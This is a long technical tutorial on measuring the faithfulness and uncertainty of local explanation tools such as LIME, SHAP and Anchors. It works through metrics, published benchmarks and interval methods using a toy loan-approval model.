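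The replacement value can also change which ranking scores better. Suppose the test replaces removed features with random values from the eight applications, instead of zeros, and averages the outputs. The order A, B, C then gives 0.9, 0.65, 0.525 and 0.425, with an area of 0.613. The order A, C, B gives 0.9, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.425, with an area of 0.621. The ranking that LIME and SHAP return, A, B, C, now scores better because its area is lower.

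In images, removed pixels are usually replaced with black. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues did this in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022), but cautioned that black may not correspond to missing information. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi had a similar problem with voltage signals in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), where they removed parts of a signal by setting them to zero. The voltage during a supply interruption is already close to zero, so removing that part hardly changed the input, and the explanations located interruptions poorly.

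### Consistency and sufficiency for rules

A rule has no ranking to delete from, but it does make a claim about other inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, split that claim into two measurable parts. Let e(x) be the explanation of x. Then

consistency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), among inputs x′ with e(x′) = e(x)

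sufficiency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), among inputs x′ to which e(x) applies

Consistency covers only the inputs that receive the same explanation, while sufficiency covers every input that fits that explanation, including those the tool explained in another way.

Suppose a crude tool explains both of the loan model's approvals with "steady income" and gives other reasons for the refusals. Its consistency at our applicant is 1, because the model approved both applicants with that explanation. Its sufficiency is 0.5, because the model refuses two of the four applicants with a steady income. The rule "A = 1 and B = 1" scores 1 on both measures.

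Dasgupta and colleagues measure an anchor's sufficiency in the same way as its precision, but on inputs that arise in practice. Their measure would have shown that the rule about business owners was unreliable on real rows, where its precision was 0.10, compared with 0.96 on artificial ones.

To score a whole tool, they explain n real inputs and compute

(1/n) × Σᵢ (same classᵢ − 1) / (matchesᵢ − 1)

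For consistency, "matches" is the number of inputs in the sample with the same explanation as input i. For sufficiency, it is the number that fit input i's explanation. "Same class" is the number of matches with the same prediction as input i. Subtracting 1 excludes input i itself. An explanation that matches no other input counts as zero.

Estimates of consistency and sufficiency can fall far below the true values when few inputs in the sample share an explanation. One test used a linear model of movie reviews and a tool that highlighted every word of a review. Identical reviews get identical predictions, so the tool's true consistency and sufficiency are both 1. Its estimated scores were both 0 because no two reviews were the same. Anchors scored 0.54 and 0.61, and a tool that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Estimates also need more data when there are more possible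 explanations. A decision tree with 2,048 leaves, used as its own explanation, needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9, although the true value was 1.

LIME can fail on consistency because of its bins. In the earlier model that outputs 1 only above the age of 87.5, an 80-year-old and a 90-year-old get the same bar of 0.50 but opposite predictions. SHAP has perfect consistency in theory, because two people with the same contributions and the same base value must have the same prediction. But exact matches are rare, so SHAP's estimated consistency on a census dataset of incomes was only 0.02. Rounding raised it to 0.95, but the same rounding left it at zero on a chess dataset.

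The scores also depend on who is in the data. When the census records were split into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). A bank that tests a tool on last year's applicants should therefore test it again if its customers change.

### Benchmarks of LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE

Bodria and colleagues compared the four tools on data about incomes and German borrowers. They trained a logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees on each dataset, and evaluated the explanations of 50 test records for each model. Fidelity here is the agreement between the surrogate's predicted class and the model's. Faithfulness is the correlation score based on removing features, a score that rules can't have.

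| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Faithfulness | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.44 | | |

The low fidelity reported for SHAP probably reflects the classifier used to measure it more than SHAP itself. SHAP has no surrogate, so the researchers trained a classifier on the sum of its values and measured how often that classifier matched the model. But the sum and the base value together equal the model's output, so a single cut-off on the sum would reproduce every decision. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the low fidelity, since the lowest score (0.61) came from the logistic regression, where SHAP can compute contributions directly. The result is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that SHAP may not explain one type of boosted tree well.

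One score isn't enough to judge an explanation. For a boosted-tree model of incomes, LIME had a fidelity of 0.98 but a faithfulness of 0.03. The surrogate nearly always predicted the same class as the model, but its weights were, on average, almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing each feature. The standard deviation of faithfulness was 0.32, so the correlation must have been negative for many records. SHAP had higher faithfulness for most models. LIME scored higher for the logistic regression on German borrowers, 0.23 to 0.19, but with standard deviations of about 0.6 and only 50 records, that difference isn't meaningful.

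No tool passed their monotonicity test, which adds features from least to most important and expects the model's performance to rise each time.

Naretto and colleagues extended the comparison to DALEX, another package that divides a prediction among features, and to data on criminal defendants. For a logistic regression trained on the defendant data, fidelity was 0.95 for LIME, 0.83 for SHAP, 0.82 for LORE, 0.53 for Anchors and 0.23 for DALEX. To score DALEX, as with SHAP, the researchers had to build a simple model from its output.

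*A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences* compared methods on 304 public datasets. The approximations in LIME and SHAP were efficient when there were many features but lacked precision for individual predictions. Methods that evaluate groups of features gave better local explanations but required a lot of computation on datasets with many features.

### The 2026 power-quality study

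The voltage study by Chen and colleagues appears unfavorable to both LIME and SHAP. Their neural network sorts waveforms into 15 kinds of disturbance and a normal class. On 300 waveforms, they compared LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP for arbitrary models) with occlusion, which sets a sliding window of the signal to zero and records the drop in probability. Their own method, the B-explanation, repeats occlusion on 100 slightly different versions of the network.

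| Method | Model calls or samples | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 74 | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
| B-explanation (mean) | 7,400 | 0.263 | 0.461 | 0.159 |
| LIME | 128 | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.052 |
| KernelSHAP | 128 | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.025 |

"Monotonicity" has a different meaning here. It is the rank correlation between each window's relevance and the drop in probability when only that window is set to zero, so it is closer to AIX360's faithfulness score.

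The B-explanation, which has the best deletion and insertion scores, used 58 times as many model calls as the samples allowed to LIME and KernelSHAP. The number of calls can't fully explain the monotonicity scores, though, because plain occlusion scored highest with only 74. A more likely reason is that the monotonicity test repeats the measurement occlusion makes. Even so, occlusion scored only 0.22, perhaps because the researchers averaged overlapping windows and dropped the signs before scoring. LIME's 0.05 should therefore be compared with 0.22 rather than with a perfect score of 1.

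The study also used only 128 samples, which the researchers called a common default. They divided each 640-point signal into 40 blocks of 16 points and treated each block as a feature. According to Amparore and colleagues, the SHAP package's default for F features is 2F + 2¹¹ samples, or 2,128 here. The scores in the other columns are also much closer, with LIME matching occlusion on deletion and KernelSHAP scoring slightly above occlusion on insertion. The study shows that 128 samples gave poor rankings of windows on this network, but it doesn't establish that either tool would do as badly with its usual settings.

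### Evaluation libraries and default scores

LIME and SHAP don't run removal tests on their own output. Anchors is the only main tool that displays a faithfulness measure, its precision, by default. LIME computes R-squared but doesn't show it on the chart. SHAP's additivity check and the convergence error of Integrated Gradients test only the arithmetic. Users need a separate library for any other test.

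Quantus is one of the most widely used libraries for evaluating explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of measures: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic measures. By June 2025 it had more than 30 measures but no datasets of its own, according to *XAI-Units* (2025). *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a new way to estimate explanation quality to Quantus, and at least three papers from 2026 rely on the library.

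Those papers show that users still have to choose the measures and their settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selected only two of the faithfulness measures as well suited to classifying tabular data. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) changed several recommended settings and, for all but one measure, switched off the step that takes absolute values. With that step on, a feature that strongly lowers the score ranks as highly important, so a deletion test removes it early and the score rises. For images, *NObSP* (2026) deleted whole regions because the explanations it tested were too coarse for a measure that changes single pixels. It also reported several measures because no single one is neutral across types of explanation.

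*OpenXAI* (2022) describes datasets, explanation methods, measures and public leaderboards, and promises regular updates. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) describes a later library that also compares methods on a set of measures, and states that the field still had no consensus on how to measure an explanation's quality.

Using more measures doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful if the measures disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found such disagreements and proposed testing the measures themselves by their diagnosticity, the probability that a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Computing diagnosticity requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful.

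If a tool does badly on an ordinary model, the fault may lie with the tool or with odd behavior in the model. *XAI-Units* avoids this ambiguity by testing tools on models whose behavior is known in advance, so only the tool can be at fault. The loan model serves the same purpose on a small scale, and anyone can build a similar one to try out a tool before using it on real decisions.

### When two tools disagree about one prediction

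Users often notice a problem because two tools give different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25 interviewees, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

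Almost all of them (24) said that the numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. For two explanations and their k most important features, the main ones are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Number of features in both top-k lists / k |
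| Rank agreement | Number in both lists at the same position / k |
| Sign agreement | Number in both lists with the same sign / k |

A fourth measure requires both the same position and the same sign. Two more compare the order of features the user chooses, such as salary and credit score.

We can test the agreement measures on two of the earlier SHAP results for the loan applicant. With equally weighted applications as the background, A and B have the highest values, at 0.1875 each. With a background where 80 percent have a steady income, B is highest at 0.225 and C is second at 0.10. For k = 2, the lists share only B, so feature and sign agreement are both 0.5. Rank agreement depends on the order of A and B in the first list, which is arbitrary because they are tied. It is 0 if A is listed first and 0.5 if B is.

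The researchers tested six explanation methods on eight models and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) later applied feature and rank agreement to models that summarize text.

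Much disagreement has nothing to do with error. Both SHAP results above are exact, and they differ because they compare the applicant with different people. Even the sign can change this way. In the variant of the loan model where a steady income adds 0.2 for people with no missed payments and subtracts 0.3 for everyone else, the same applicant gets these numbers for A:

| Question | A's number |
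|---|---|
| How much higher do inputs with a steady income score on average? (LIME, default kernel) | −0.01 |
| What is A's share of the difference from the average application? (SHAP) | +0.04 |
| What is A's share of the difference from the all-zeros application? (SHAP) | −0.05 |
| How much would she lose without a steady income? (two model calls) | 0.20 |

All four numbers are correct, but only the last would help the bank tell her what would happen if she lost her job. Bodria and colleagues found a real example with DALEX, which offers two ways to divide a prediction into contributions. For one person in the income data, the contribution of sex was positive in one chart and negative in the other.

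Other disagreements come from error, such as too few samples, a software bug or explanations of two different classes. To find the cause, a user can first give both tools the same output scale and class and, where the tools allow it, the same background data. If the difference remains, the user can increase the number of samples. If the difference then shrinks, sampling error caused at least part of it. If it stays the same, the tools are probably measuring different quantities, and the user has to decide which one matters.

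Agreement between two explanations doesn't prove that they are faithful either, because both can leave out the same thing. LIME and SHAP rank the loan applicant's features identically, but neither chart shows that A and B affect the prediction only in combination. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations a goal when training the model, which may spare users some confusion but doesn't rule out such shared omissions.

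### What additive contributions cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, an additive explanation from a complete and linear method can be no better than a guess, however accurately it is computed. Such methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives contributions that add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. A linear method treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of one function per feature.

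For example, a model that uses only income might give a score of 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.7 at the applicant's income of 50,000. A complete method must then give income a contribution of 0.5. In one version of the model, the score keeps rising after 50,000. In another, it peaks at 0.8 at an income of 45,000 and is still falling at 50,000. The applicant's explanation is the same for both versions, although a raise would increase her score in the first and lower it in the second.

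The theorem extends this to models with many features. A user who sees only the contributions wants to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the user's method by its success on the least favorable model under each possibility. By that standard, no method generally beats random guessing. A positive contribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a contribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant.

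In one study of clinical trials, researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The theorem shows that the values couldn't establish this, though the researchers may still have been right.

The result holds only if the features can take more than a few values, so it doesn't formally cover the yes/no loan model. The family of models must also be flexible enough to behave differently near the instance than further away, as ordinary neural networks are. The result doesn't apply to linear models, since most methods describe them correctly.

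Real models may be much better behaved than the worst case, so the researchers also proved that these methods often fail on average over a family of polynomial models, and reported failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Someone who knows more about the model, for example that the score never falls as income rises, can still draw conclusions that the contributions alone don't support.

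Defenders of SHAP could also reply, correctly, that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change, and that its values still divide the difference from the baseline as defined. But accepting this reply means giving up on SHAP for predicting such effects, which is what many readers want it for. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME because its weights needn't add up to a particular total, although the researchers note that local methods also become unreliable for questions about inputs outside the neighborhood they cover.

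Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model repeatedly. The bank can enter incomes of 51,000, 55,000 and 60,000 and compare the scores to see whether a raise would help the applicant. An auditor can vary a feature the model should ignore and check whether the output changes.

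## Finding out how certain an explanation is

Entering an income of 51,000 into the bank's model gives the same score every time, but the explanation of that score can vary. A tool that samples at random returns slightly different numbers on each run, and even an exact calculation would give different numbers if the bank had trained its model on other applicants. Explanation outputs seldom show how large these differences are. Readers can easily think they do, because people use the word "confidence" for several other numbers.

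### Five numbers that people call confidence

| Number | Value for the loan applicant | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.9 | The model's own score for approval |
| R-squared of LIME's surrogate | 0.73 | How much of the variation in the model's outputs the surrogate reproduces |
| Precision of the rule "A and B" | 1.00 | The share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same class |
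| Interval around A's contribution | 0.04 to 0.34 | The values that a limited sample leaves plausible |
| Agreement across retrained models | 97 of 100 | How many retrained models rank A above C |

The interval assumes a tool that makes ten random draws, and the agreement assumes a moderate amount of variation between training runs.

When a well-calibrated model gives cases a 0.9 probability of belonging to a class, about nine in ten of them do. *Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) points out that a model can give a probability of 85 percent and still be highly uncertain about that figure. A probability near 0.5 can come from a model that has seen many similar cases with mixed outcomes, or from one that has seen hardly any. Researchers call uncertainty from mixed outcomes aleatoric and uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic. Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose withholding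 an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, because it would describe the model's behavior where it had little training data.

Neither R-squared nor precision is the probability that an explanation is right. R-squared isn't a probability, so a value of 0.73 doesn't mean a 73 percent chance. Precision is a probability about inputs.

The "95 percent" in a 95 percent interval describes the method used to compute the interval. If someone repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the value that unlimited sampling would give.

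Agreement across retrained models is the share of training runs that produce the same explanation. It can be high even when the explanation is worthless. For example, a tool that always returns the first column would have perfect agreement.

### Sampling error in contributions

Suppose a tool estimates A's contribution by putting the three features in a random order and drawing one of the eight applications as background. It then switches the background's features to the applicant's values one at a time, in that order, and records how much the score changes when it switches A.

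The change is 0.5 if the drawn application has no steady income and B is 1 by the time the tool reaches A. Otherwise it is zero. The chance of 0.5 is 3/8, so the average over many draws is 0.1875, which is the correct contribution. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.5 × √(3/8 × 5/8) = 0.242, which is larger than the contribution.

The standard error of an average of n draws is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by √n. For ten draws it is 0.077, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.1875 ± 0.15.

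C's change is either 0.2 or zero, with equal chances, so its standard deviation is 0.1. A's and C's changes are independent in this example, so their variances add up:

| Draws | Standard error of A's contribution | Standard error of the gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| 36 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

The true gap between A and C is 0.1875 − 0.10 = 0.0875. After ten draws, that is barely more than one standard error, and C would rank above A in about 13 percent of such runs. With 100 draws, the gap is more than three standard errors, so their order is fairly reliable.

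When features aren't independent, the errors in their scores may rise and fall together. To test whether one feature ranks above another, it is therefore better to calculate the difference between their scores in each draw and find the standard error of those differences than to compare two separate intervals.

Real tools use better sampling schemes. If the tool averaged over all eight background applications for each order, A's change would be either 0.125 or 0.25, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.242 to 0.0625. If it also ran every order forwards and backwards, the loan example would have no sampling error.

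If a tool doesn't return a standard error, the user can run it 20 times with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws) and calculate the standard deviation of each weight across the runs. This also works for LIME. Fixing the seed makes a chart reproducible but only hides the variation.

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) repeated LIME on the same instances and compared the top five features from each pair of runs. The overlap score was the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.65 for German borrowers and 0.77 for criminal defendants. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67, so a typical pair of runs on the German data differed in one feature. The experiments limited each run to 500 model calls, a tenth of LIME's default,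 so default runs should vary less.

### Sampling error in rules

The precision printed under a rule is also an estimate. The Anchors search allows for sampling error when it decides whether to accept a rule, but the output shows the estimate without an interval. Anyone who knows the number of samples n can add one with Wilson's formula for a proportion p:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95 percent

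For a precision of 0.96, the interval is about 0.90 to 0.98 with 100 samples and 0.95 to 0.97 with 1,000. If the user asked for a precision of at least 0.95, 100 samples are too few to tell whether the rule meets that threshold. The interval is approximate for Anchors because the search sets the number of samples as it runs.

The interval also applies only to the kind of inputs the tool sampled. For the earlier rule about business owners, a million artificial samples would give a very narrow interval around 0.96, even though the rule is wrong for most real owners.

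Wilson's interval doesn't show whether another run would return the same conditions. To find out, the user has to repeat the search with different seeds and count how often each rule appears.

### Intervals from a Bayesian surrogate

LIME returns a single value for each weight. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which date from 2021, return a range of plausible values instead. They fit the same kinds of surrogate as LIME and Kernel SHAP, but with Bayesian regression, which starts from an assumption about the weights (the prior) and updates it with data. Chugh and colleagues set out the shared model, which in the notation used for LIME is

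f(xᵢ) = Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise with variance σ²/πᵢ

The noise term is the difference between the model and the surrogate. Its variance is smaller for perturbations close to the instance, where the kernel weight πᵢ is high. The prior puts every weight around zero with variance σ². After the tool has run the model on its perturbations, the best estimate of the weights is

β̂ = VZᵀWy, with V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

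Z is the table of ones and zeros, W holds the kernel weights, y holds the model's outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is also the formula for ridge regression with a penalty of 1, LIME's default, so the middle of each credible interval is close to LIME's bar. The uncertainty of weight j is σ√Vⱼⱼ, with σ estimated mainly from the surrogate's errors. The tool uses this uncertainty to calculate the credible interval, which contains the weight with a stated probability if the assumptions hold.

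For the loan applicant, with equal kernel weights and ignoring the small effect of the prior, the 95 percent interval for A's bar is about 0.20 to 0.30 with 100 perturbations and about 0.243 to 0.257 with 5,000. More perturbations narrow the interval around 0.25, but the surrogate's output still differs from the model's by 0.125 at every input. Bayesian regression treats these differences as noise that averages out, although they come from the interaction between A and B.

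A narrow interval means that the tool has estimated the surrogate's weight precisely, but the weight can still be unfaithful to the model. Whether the surrogate matches the model has to be checked separately. The interval also doesn't account for how the weight would change with a different kernel width or binning or, in BayesSHAP, a different background.

EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), which Chugh and colleagues introduced, aims to narrow the intervals with fewer model calls. BayesLIME already chooses perturbations for which the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, but this can lead it far from the instance. EAGLE gives each candidate perturbation z the score

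π(z) × zᵀVz

The second factor is large when z would reveal most about the uncertain weights, and the kernel weight π(z) favors candidates near the instance. The tool starts with 10 perturbations, then repeatedly scores 1,000 candidates and runs the model on the 10 highest-scoring ones, up to 500 perturbations in total. The table gives the average overlap between the top five features in repeated runs, and the number of model calls EAGLE needed to match BayesLIME at 500 calls.

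| Data | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Calls EAGLE needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 390 |
| German borrowers | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 | 340 |
| Incomes | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 | 310 |
| Telescope signals | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 310 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 380 |
| Photographs | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 390 |

EAGLE was the most stable of nine methods on four of the six datasets. Tilia, which uses a small decision tree as its surrogate, was more stable than EAGLE on the defendant dataset (0.834), and GLIME, which samples only near the instance, was more stable on the photograph dataset (0.920).

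The last column compares how far each tool had shrunk the region of plausible weights. That region's size depends on V, which doesn't contain the model's outputs, so a surrogate that fits badly can score as well as one that fits perfectly. Chugh and colleagues also prove that halving the error in the weights takes about four times as many calls, but they assume the model is a weighted sum plus noise.

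On the defendant data, with 500 calls to the model, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds to produce an explanation, BayesLIME 14.6 seconds and LIME 0.11 seconds. Judging by LIME's times for smaller samples, its default of 5,000 perturbations would take about one second. For a model this fast, taking more ordinary samples is probably the faster way to get a stable explanation. EAGLE makes more sense when each call to the model is slow or costs money.

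### Retraining the model

Perfect sampling leaves another source of uncertainty, because the model itself depends on which applicants happened to be in the training data. Bootstrap retraining measures the effect on one explanation:

1. Draw rows at random from the training data, putting each row back after drawing it, until the new dataset is as large as the original.
2. Train a new model on it with the same settings.
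3. Explain the same instance, with the same background and enough samples to make sampling error negligible.
4. Repeat this about 100 times.
5. For each feature, report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of its contributions, and the share of models that give it the same sign or rank.

Suppose that when the loan model is retrained, the coefficients of AB and C vary independently around 0.5 and 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05. A's contribution is always 3/8 of the AB coefficient, and C's is always half of the C coefficient. The gap between the two contributions then has a standard deviation of √(0.0375² + 0.025²) = 0.045. If the variation follows a bell curve, A's contribution is larger than C's in about 97 of 100 retrained models.

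The tool calculates the contributions exactly here, so an interval for sampling error would have zero width. If it had also used only ten draws, the two errors together would give the gap a standard deviation of √(0.083² + 0.045²) = 0.094, which is larger than the gap. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, reviewed 92 papers on uncertainty from data, models, explanation methods and human users, and found that researchers mostly study these sources in isolation. An interval from one method usually leaves out the other sources.

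The bank used one particular model to decide on an applicant, so an explanation of that decision can be accurate even if every retrained model would have relied on different features. Retraining matters more for drawing a general lesson, such as that lending decisions depend mainly on steady income. Some retrained models may also reach a different decision, so it's worth recording how many do.

### Interval-valued SHAP for decision trees

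Retraining 100 times is slow and requires the training data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for decision trees and random forests that needs less computation. The method keeps each tree's structure and changes only the values at its leaves, the end points where the tree gives its predictions.

A leaf's value is the share of its training rows that belong to the class, n out of N. If the leaf received m more rows with unknown outcomes, the share could be anywhere from

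n / (N + m) to (n + m) / (N + m)

If 20 of a leaf's 50 rows are in the class, adding two rows gives a class proportion between 0.385 and 0.423. The user chooses only the total number of extra rows, often 2. In the pessimistic version, the software puts these rows in whichever leaves change the contribution most. The averaging version averages over random placements, which gives narrower intervals.

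SHAP contributions are easy to update because each is a weighted sum of the leaf values. The weights depend on the tree's structure, the instance and the background, but not on the leaf values. To find the lowest possible contribution, the software uses the low end of the value range for each leaf with a positive weight and the high end for each leaf with a negative weight.

In an example from the paper, a decision tree predicts that a patient doesn't have diabetes. With two extra rows, the pessimistic intervals for the sizes of the three largest contributions are:

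| Feature | Size of the contribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose and body mass index both stay above age in importance. Their intervals overlap, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that either could be the most important feature. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, overlap alone doesn't establish this, because the high end of one interval and the low end of the other may require leaf values that can't occur together.

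To see how large the effect can be, suppose the loan model is a tree with a separate leaf for each of the eight applications. The applicant's leaf holds only ten past applicants, nine of them approved, and all the other leaves are very large. With five extra rows, her leaf's value can range from 9/15 = 0.60 to 14/15 = 0.93. A's contribution then ranges from 0.100 to 0.197 and C's from 0.013 to 0.110, so the intervals overlap. But the leaf's value is multiplied by 7/24 in both contributions, so A's is always exactly 0.0875 above C's. To rank the two features, the software should therefore calculate the interval of the difference between their contributions, which takes no more work.

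Zhu and colleagues compared the widths of their intervals with the spread of contributions over 100 bootstrap retrainings. The rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. So for forests, the intervals are a good guide to which features' contributions would vary most under retraining, and they take less compute than retraining does. But a rank correlation compares only order, so these results don't show that the intervals are wide enough to contain the retrained values. Retraining can also change the splits in the tree, which this method holds fixed.

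### Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations, a method that Löfström and colleagues extended in 2024, first corrects the model's probability and then gives every feature weight an interval. It needs calibration data, a set of past cases with known outcomes that the model didn't use in training. For yes/no outcomes it uses a procedure called Venn-Abers calibration:

1. Run the model on the calibration cases and on the new case to get their scores.
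2. Add the new case to the calibration data as if its outcome were "no". Fit a step function that converts scores into observed frequencies and never falls as the score rises. Its value at the new case's score is the lower bound.
3. Repeat with the outcome "yes" to get the upper bound.
4. Combine the bounds into a single estimate, upper / (1 − lower + upper).

The new case's outcome is either "no" or "yes", so one of the two fits used the correct outcome. A wide interval means that few calibration cases had similar scores.

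Suppose the loan applicant's score falls on a step with 19 past applicants, 17 of whom the bank approved, and adding her doesn't change where the step begins and ends. The bounds are 17/20 = 0.85 and 18/20 = 0.90, and the estimate is 0.90/1.05 = 0.857.

To find a feature's weight, the method changes the feature's value, calibrates the new score in the same way and subtracts the result from the original estimate. Without a steady income, the applicant might land on a step with 7 approvals among 19 people. The bounds are then 0.35 and 0.40, and the estimate is 0.381. The weight of steady income is 0.857 − 0.381 = 0.476, with an interval from 0.857 − 0.40 = 0.457 to 0.857 − 0.35 = 0.507. For features with many possible values, the method averages over several changed copies.

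This weight measures what happens when one feature changes, so it comes closer to the real drop of 0.5 than LIME's bar or SHAP's contribution does. But it describes the calibrated probability, which can differ from the score the bank's software used.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The subtraction uses the single estimate 0.857, although the applicant's own probability could be from 0.85 to 0.90. If both probabilities varied within their bounds, A's weight could be from 0.45 to 0.55. The guarantee behind the calibration also assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. That is plausible for a real applicant but not for an altered copy of one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the weights.

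### Venn bounds for a rule

A related technique measures how well a rule approximates the model on real cases. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, set aside calibration rows, pick out the n rows that satisfy the rule, and run the model on them. If k of those rows get the class named in the rule, the bounds are

lower = k / (n + 1), upper = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

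For the rule about business owners, 4 of the 40 real owners match, so the bounds are 4/41 = 0.10 and 5/41 = 0.12. The bounds refer to the model's label, not the real outcome, so they measure faithfulness.

The Venn bounds are two possible probabilities for the next case, one for each label the model might give it, and they always differ by 1/(n + 1). They are not a confidence interval for precision. If 96 of 100 rows match, the bounds are 0.950 and 0.960, while Wilson's 95 percent interval runs from 0.90 to 0.98. A reader who mistook the bounds for a 95 percent interval would think the precision is known much more exactly than it is.

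Alkhatib and colleagues used the bounds to compare Anchors with association rules on 12 datasets. They built the association rules by searching the conditions in the Anchors rules for those that often occur together with a class. In the comparison, they first counted every rule equally and then gave more weight to rules that covered more rows.

When every rule counted equally, the association rules had significantly narrower bounds and higher lower bounds for the model's label than the Anchors rules did. On a bank's marketing data, the average distance between the bounds was 0.01 for association rules and 0.38 for Anchors. An average this large means that many Anchors rules applied to very few calibration rows or to none, in which case the bounds are 0 and 1. The association rules had an advantage here because the search for them had already discarded rare conditions.

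After weighting by coverage, the difference in width was no longer significant, and Anchors had the narrower bounds on the marketing data. Anchors did significantly better when cases with no applicable rule counted as zero, because its rules covered nearly every case. On the phishing website data, the association rules covered only 62 percent of cases. Neither method is clearly better, but these results are a reason to check each rule's own bounds rather than rely on an average for the tool.

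### Intervals for averages over a dataset

Analysts often average the size of SHAP contributions over many people to rank features for the model as a whole. Whitehouse and colleagues provide confidence intervals for such averages, but these intervals don't apply to a single prediction.

In the loan model, the contribution of A (steady income) is 0.1875 for applicants with a steady income and no missed payments, and 0.0625 for those with a steady income and missed payments. For applicants without a steady income, it is −0.1875 or −0.0625, depending on B. The average size, ignoring sign, is 0.125, although no applicant has a contribution of that size. A random sample of 10,000 applicants would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.124 to 0.126 for this average. More data would make the average more certain but would not make the individual contributions more alike.

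The intervals by Whitehouse and colleagues also describe the true relationship between features and outcomes, not a particular trained model. For a single point, the researchers cite a separate method that requires this relationship to be smooth. It converges more slowly than averaging, which normally needs four times as much data to halve the error.

*ϕ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a table for whole datasets that reports several of these numbers separately. For the features with the largest average SHAP values, it lists each feature's coefficient in a linear surrogate, with a confidence interval. It also gives the surrogate's R-squared and a measure of how much the coefficients change under bootstrap sampling. This bootstrap resamples only the rows that the table explains and leaves the model unchanged, so "bootstrap" in a report doesn't necessarily mean that the model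 was retrained.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a feature can have a large average SHAP value and a coefficient of zero. This happens if low and high values of the feature raise the score equally. A narrow interval around zero would then correctly describe the linear trend, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

### What the tools report by default

Förster and colleagues observe that traditional explanation methods often omit uncertainty, and this is true of the most widely used tools.

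| Tool | Uncertainty information in the normal output |
|---|---|
| LIME | None for the weights |
| SHAP | None in most cases, since the error fields are usually empty |
| permshap | Standard errors when it samples |
| Anchors | Precision, without an interval |
| LUX | A certainty value for the rule, but not for how the rule would vary |
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP | A credible interval for each weight |
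| EAGLE | Weights with their estimated uncertainty |
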